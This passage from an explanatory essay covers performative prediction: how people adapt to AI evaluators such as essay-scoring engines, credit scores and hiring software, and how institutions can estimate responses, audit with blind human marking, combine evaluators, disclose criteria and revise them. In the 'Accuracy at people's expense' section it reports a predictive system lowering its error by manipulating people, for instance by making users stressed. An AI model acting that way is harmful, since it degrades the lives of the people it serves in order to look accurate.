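Developers who only retrain see how people respond to the model in use and assume they would respond the same way to any other. Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method instead. Developers first deploy a variety of randomly chosen models and use the resulting data to estimate the distribution map, which links each model to people's responses. They then use the map to calculate the performative risk of untried models, and choose the model with the lowest risk.

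In the earlier college example, telling students their predicted chance of passing changed their real chance. Suppose the college gives preparation a weight of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 in three randomly chosen groups, and 70%, 74% and 78% of the prepared students pass. Each extra 0.1 of weight raises their pass rate by two percentage points. If the unprepared students' pass rate falls at the same pace, the college can work out what would happen at any other weight. The average error would be lowest at a weight of 0.333, whereas retraining would have stopped at 0.25.

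In a simulation of credit scoring, the two-stage method needed a few thousand cases to find a good model. A trial-and-error search that did not model people's response had still not finished after a million. Retraining settled on less accurate models than either. But the test favoured the two-stage method, because the simulated borrowers responded linearly, exactly as it assumes.

Real people are less predictable, and *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) notes that the true pattern of response is unknown in practice. *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2023) analyses how much error a wrong assumption about that pattern can add. Four times as much data roughly halves the error from having too little data, but no amount of data removes the error from assuming the wrong kind of response. Methods that assume almost nothing about the response avoid the latter error but can be extremely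 slow. With ten adjustable settings, the guarantee for one such method implies that halving the error takes about 2,000 times as much data. A roughly correct model of people's behaviour can therefore be much better than none.

The first stage is an experiment on the people the evaluator judges. An applicant could lose a place because the college happened to be trying out an unusual model. *Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data* (2021) argues that experiments that adjust as data come in must meet the same ethical standards as ordinary trials, including informed consent. *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks* (2017) says researchers should check whether they need the experiment at all, or could learn the same from a smaller one.

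The Kenyan phone study, the closest real example of this first stage, met these standards fairly well. Björkegren and colleagues told people what the app would record before they installed it, and participants opted in again each week. They could earn money but had no loan at stake. Consent means much less when people would lose a job or a visa by refusing. Developers could experiment on practice tests instead, but people may adapt less when little is at stake.

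Developers can sometimes use existing variation in scores to learn how a score affects the person who receives it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method that treats the prediction a person received as one possible cause of what happened next. It requires a record of every prediction and works only under certain conditions, for instance when scores come in steps. An engine that rounds 3.49 down to 3 and 3.51 up to 4 gives different marks to essays it scored almost the same, so if their writers later do differently on average, the mark is a likely cause. This comparison shows how a higher mark affects students, but not how they would respond to different criteria.

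### Accuracy at people's expense

Even with a perfect distribution map, developers could choose a model that predicts well because it makes people more predictable. *Performative Power* suggests that a video platform could reward creators for consistency to make their audiences easier to forecast. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (2020) describes a hypothetical app that tries to reduce stress in high-risk users. The platform that predicts their stress could lower its error by making them stressed. The paper also quotes the law professor Frank Pasquale's worry that once Facebook has predicted how loyal customers will be, it has "a financial interest in making it true."

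The college's optimal model has the same problem, since it lowers the unprepared students' pass rate to 23.3%. Miller and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for bad outcomes to the measure of error. If the college adds the unprepared students' failure rate to the average squared error and minimises the total, the best weight falls from 0.333 to 0.167. The unprepared students' pass rate then rises to 26.7%, but the prepared students' pass rate falls from 76.7% to 73.3%.

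Adding this penalty would not change the model that retraining produces. Each round treats the students' results as fixed, so the penalty is the same for every model the college could choose. Developers who care about the effects of their predictions therefore have to anticipate those effects.

### Evidence the evaluator has not influenced

A good model of how people respond to an evaluator doesn't help if the marks used to judge success have drifted towards what the evaluator rewards. The most practical check is to have people mark a random sample of work without seeing the evaluator's scores. This interrupts the loop in which work adapted to the evaluator's criteria is then taken to confirm them.

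A testing company might have people mark 500 essays drawn at random from 100,000 that its engine has scored. If the engine's average for all the essays is 4.2, and it scores the sample 0.4 higher on average than people do, people would have given all 100,000 an average of about 3.8. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. The many machine scores make the estimate more precise, and the small human sample corrects their bias. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to predictions that influence outcomes.

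The same sample can help locate the problem. If the engine's scores are 0.1 too high for essays in plain language and 0.7 too high for essays full of rare words, the problem is probably how it treats rare words.

Hiding the engine's scores from markers doesn't remove any preferences they have acquired from years of reading essays written for the engine. Re-marking old essays, as described earlier, can detect those preferences, but only if the company stored the essays and their original marks before launch. The company also has to keep the markers independent, whereas Pearson's raters see its template detector's result before they decide.

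Later outcomes are better evidence where they exist, but collecting them can be expensive. The employer in an earlier example hired 100 of 1,000 applicants, and 80 of those hires did well. It could also hire 20 of the 900 rejected applicants at random. If 16 of those 20 did well, the software would look no better than chance. But with so few people, the true success rate among rejected applicants could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%, and the employer would have paid 20 salaries for that estimate. Pooling several years of such hires would narrow the range.

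This kind of evidence can help to end a criterion, as it did with the SAT's compulsory essay.

### Several unlike evaluators

Using several evaluators reduces the reward for adapting to any one of them. If an essay's mark is the average of four evaluators' marks, a trick that gains one point from a single evaluator raises the average by only a quarter of a point. Choosing one of the four at random for each essay gives the trick the same average benefit and requires one evaluation instead of four, but equally good essays may then get different marks by chance.

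Averaging several evaluators' marks works only if the evaluators really are different. Suppose each is typically off by about one mark. If their errors are unrelated, averaging four of them reduces the typical error to 0.5 marks. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 0.79, and averaging a hundred would still leave it above 0.7.

Differences in how strictly AI models mark don't help here, because a stricter model may still reward the same features. In one of the peer-review experiments, most of the benefit of rewriting a paper to suit one model carried over to others, and panels of models only partly removed self-preference.

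So models from three companies may not give an institution independent assessments. The institution can check by comparing the models' errors on the blindly marked sample. If they overrate the same essays, a human marker will probably add more than another model would. Retraining can also make evaluators more alike, since they may all be trained on data from the same adapted applicants.

### Secrecy and disclosure

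Many organisations hide their criteria to prevent gaming. Secrecy slows gaming, but people still adapt to what they think the rule is, as they did in the Kenyan experiment. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, notes that researchers have no standard way to model what people know about a rule they can't see in full.

Over time, people share what they learn about a secret rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) describes a German campaign that asked the public to donate data so that it could work out the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company. The paper considers a firm that designs its rule to withstand gaming by people who know it, but then keeps the rule secret. The "price of opacity" is how much this secrecy raises the firm's error rate, compared with publishing the rule. The paper shows that even a small misunderstanding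 of the rule can affect a large number of people.

The earlier entrance test shows why. Applicants who would score at least 60 without coaching are qualified, but the examiners set the pass mark at 70 because coaching adds up to ten points. If the pass mark is secret and applicants can buy coaching by the point, a rumour that the mark is 68 will lead people to buy just enough to reach 68. Every qualified applicant who would have scored between 60 and 69 without coaching then fails, so a two-point error in the rumour excludes people across a ten-point range. A rumour of 72 would do less harm. Only qualified applicants on 60 or 61 would give up, because they couldn't reach 72, while the rest would buy more coaching than they needed and pass.

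In experiments with data on loan requests, Ghalme and colleagues found that keeping the lender's rule secret could hurt the lender and disproportionately harmed people with few social connections. Secrecy can also help the lender, because applicants' wrong guesses about the rule sometimes cancel out the rule's own mistakes.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, use a different model and also find that publishing an algorithm benefits the firm under many conditions. In some cases the algorithm's predictions improve. They recommend using disclosure to encourage people to invest in the features a firm wants, but find that users aren't always better off.

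These arguments for disclosure are mostly theoretical, but in the Kenyan experiment, with real people, disclosure reduced accuracy even when the rules were built to withstand manipulation. Secrecy therefore probably gives better predictions at first, with an advantage that shrinks as people learn the rule. It will shrink faster if they can easily compare results.

Disclosure also helps keep criteria open to revision, because critics can use it. Les Perelman's team would have found it harder to design its nonsense generator if e-rater's features had been secret.

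An organisation could describe the qualities it rewards, show examples of work at each level and correct false rumours, while keeping its list of known templates private. Correcting rumours may take little effort, since a short writing exercise was enough to change people's behaviour in the experiments by Goergen and colleagues.

### Planned revision and legal rights

A timetable for revising criteria can limit entrenchment before it builds up. Suppose a teacher needs 60 hours to build lessons around an engine's quirks and gains the equivalent of 20 hours a year from them. The gains exceed the time spent only if the criteria last more than three years. A teacher who expects new criteria every two years has more reason to teach things that would be useful under any sensible criteria.

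Theory partly supports revising criteria in larger, less frequent steps. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review work that compares updating a model after every new case with collecting more data between updates. Updating after every case works well when people respond weakly to the model, but collecting more data first reaches a stable model faster when they respond strongly. Both approaches lead only to a stable model, so a revision schedule won't improve the criteria unless each review also uses evidence from outside the feedback loop.

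Revising the criteria makes scores from different years harder to compare, and students with good coaches will hear about the changes first. Announcing changes well in advance gives other students time to catch up. The organisation could also score one year's work under both the old and new criteria, so that universities and employers can see who would gain or lose. No known study has compared AI evaluators that have a revision timetable with ones that don't.

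The law mostly gives people ways to challenge individual decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions made by software alone that significantly affect someone. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent to make such decisions, people can ask for human intervention and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a SCHUFA credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

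The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many that assess students or filter job applications. Providers must make human oversight possible and, if a system keeps learning while in use, reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs ("feedback loops"). These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as education and hiring.

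Human review on request is a weak way to revise an evaluator's criteria, even when it helps the person who asks for it. The reviewer usually checks whether the evaluator applied its criteria correctly, not whether the criteria are good. People also tend to appeal only when they think a score is too low. A school in Texas, for example, has no reason to request a second marking of an essay whose memorised phrases earned too high a score. Appeals can therefore reveal criteria that are too harsh but rarely ones that are too generous, while reviewing a random sample can reveal both.

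### Who decides what the criteria should be

All these remedies require somebody to decide what counts as good work or a good outcome. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) explains that when predictions change outcomes, the measure of error used in training can also favour some outcomes over others. Developers have to choose the "correct" objective before training starts. The college made such a choice when it added a penalty that helped unprepared students and hurt prepared ones, and it could not have determined whether that was right by collecting more data.

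Choosing criteria is harder when the evaluator has influenced the standards of the people choosing. Going back to their old standards would not be neutral. Teachers, for example, had habits before the evaluator was introduced, some of them from earlier examinations. An institution can consult people with other standards, such as employers who read its graduates' reports or applicants its software rejected, but it still has to decide whom to ask and how much weight to give their views.

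*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) argues that the right response to performativity is continuous institutional engagement rather than a search for equilibrium. For an essay engine, this could mean a panel with rotating members and the power to change the criteria. If the panel also had to publish its reasons, later members could challenge those reasons, even if they had learned to write for the engine themselves.
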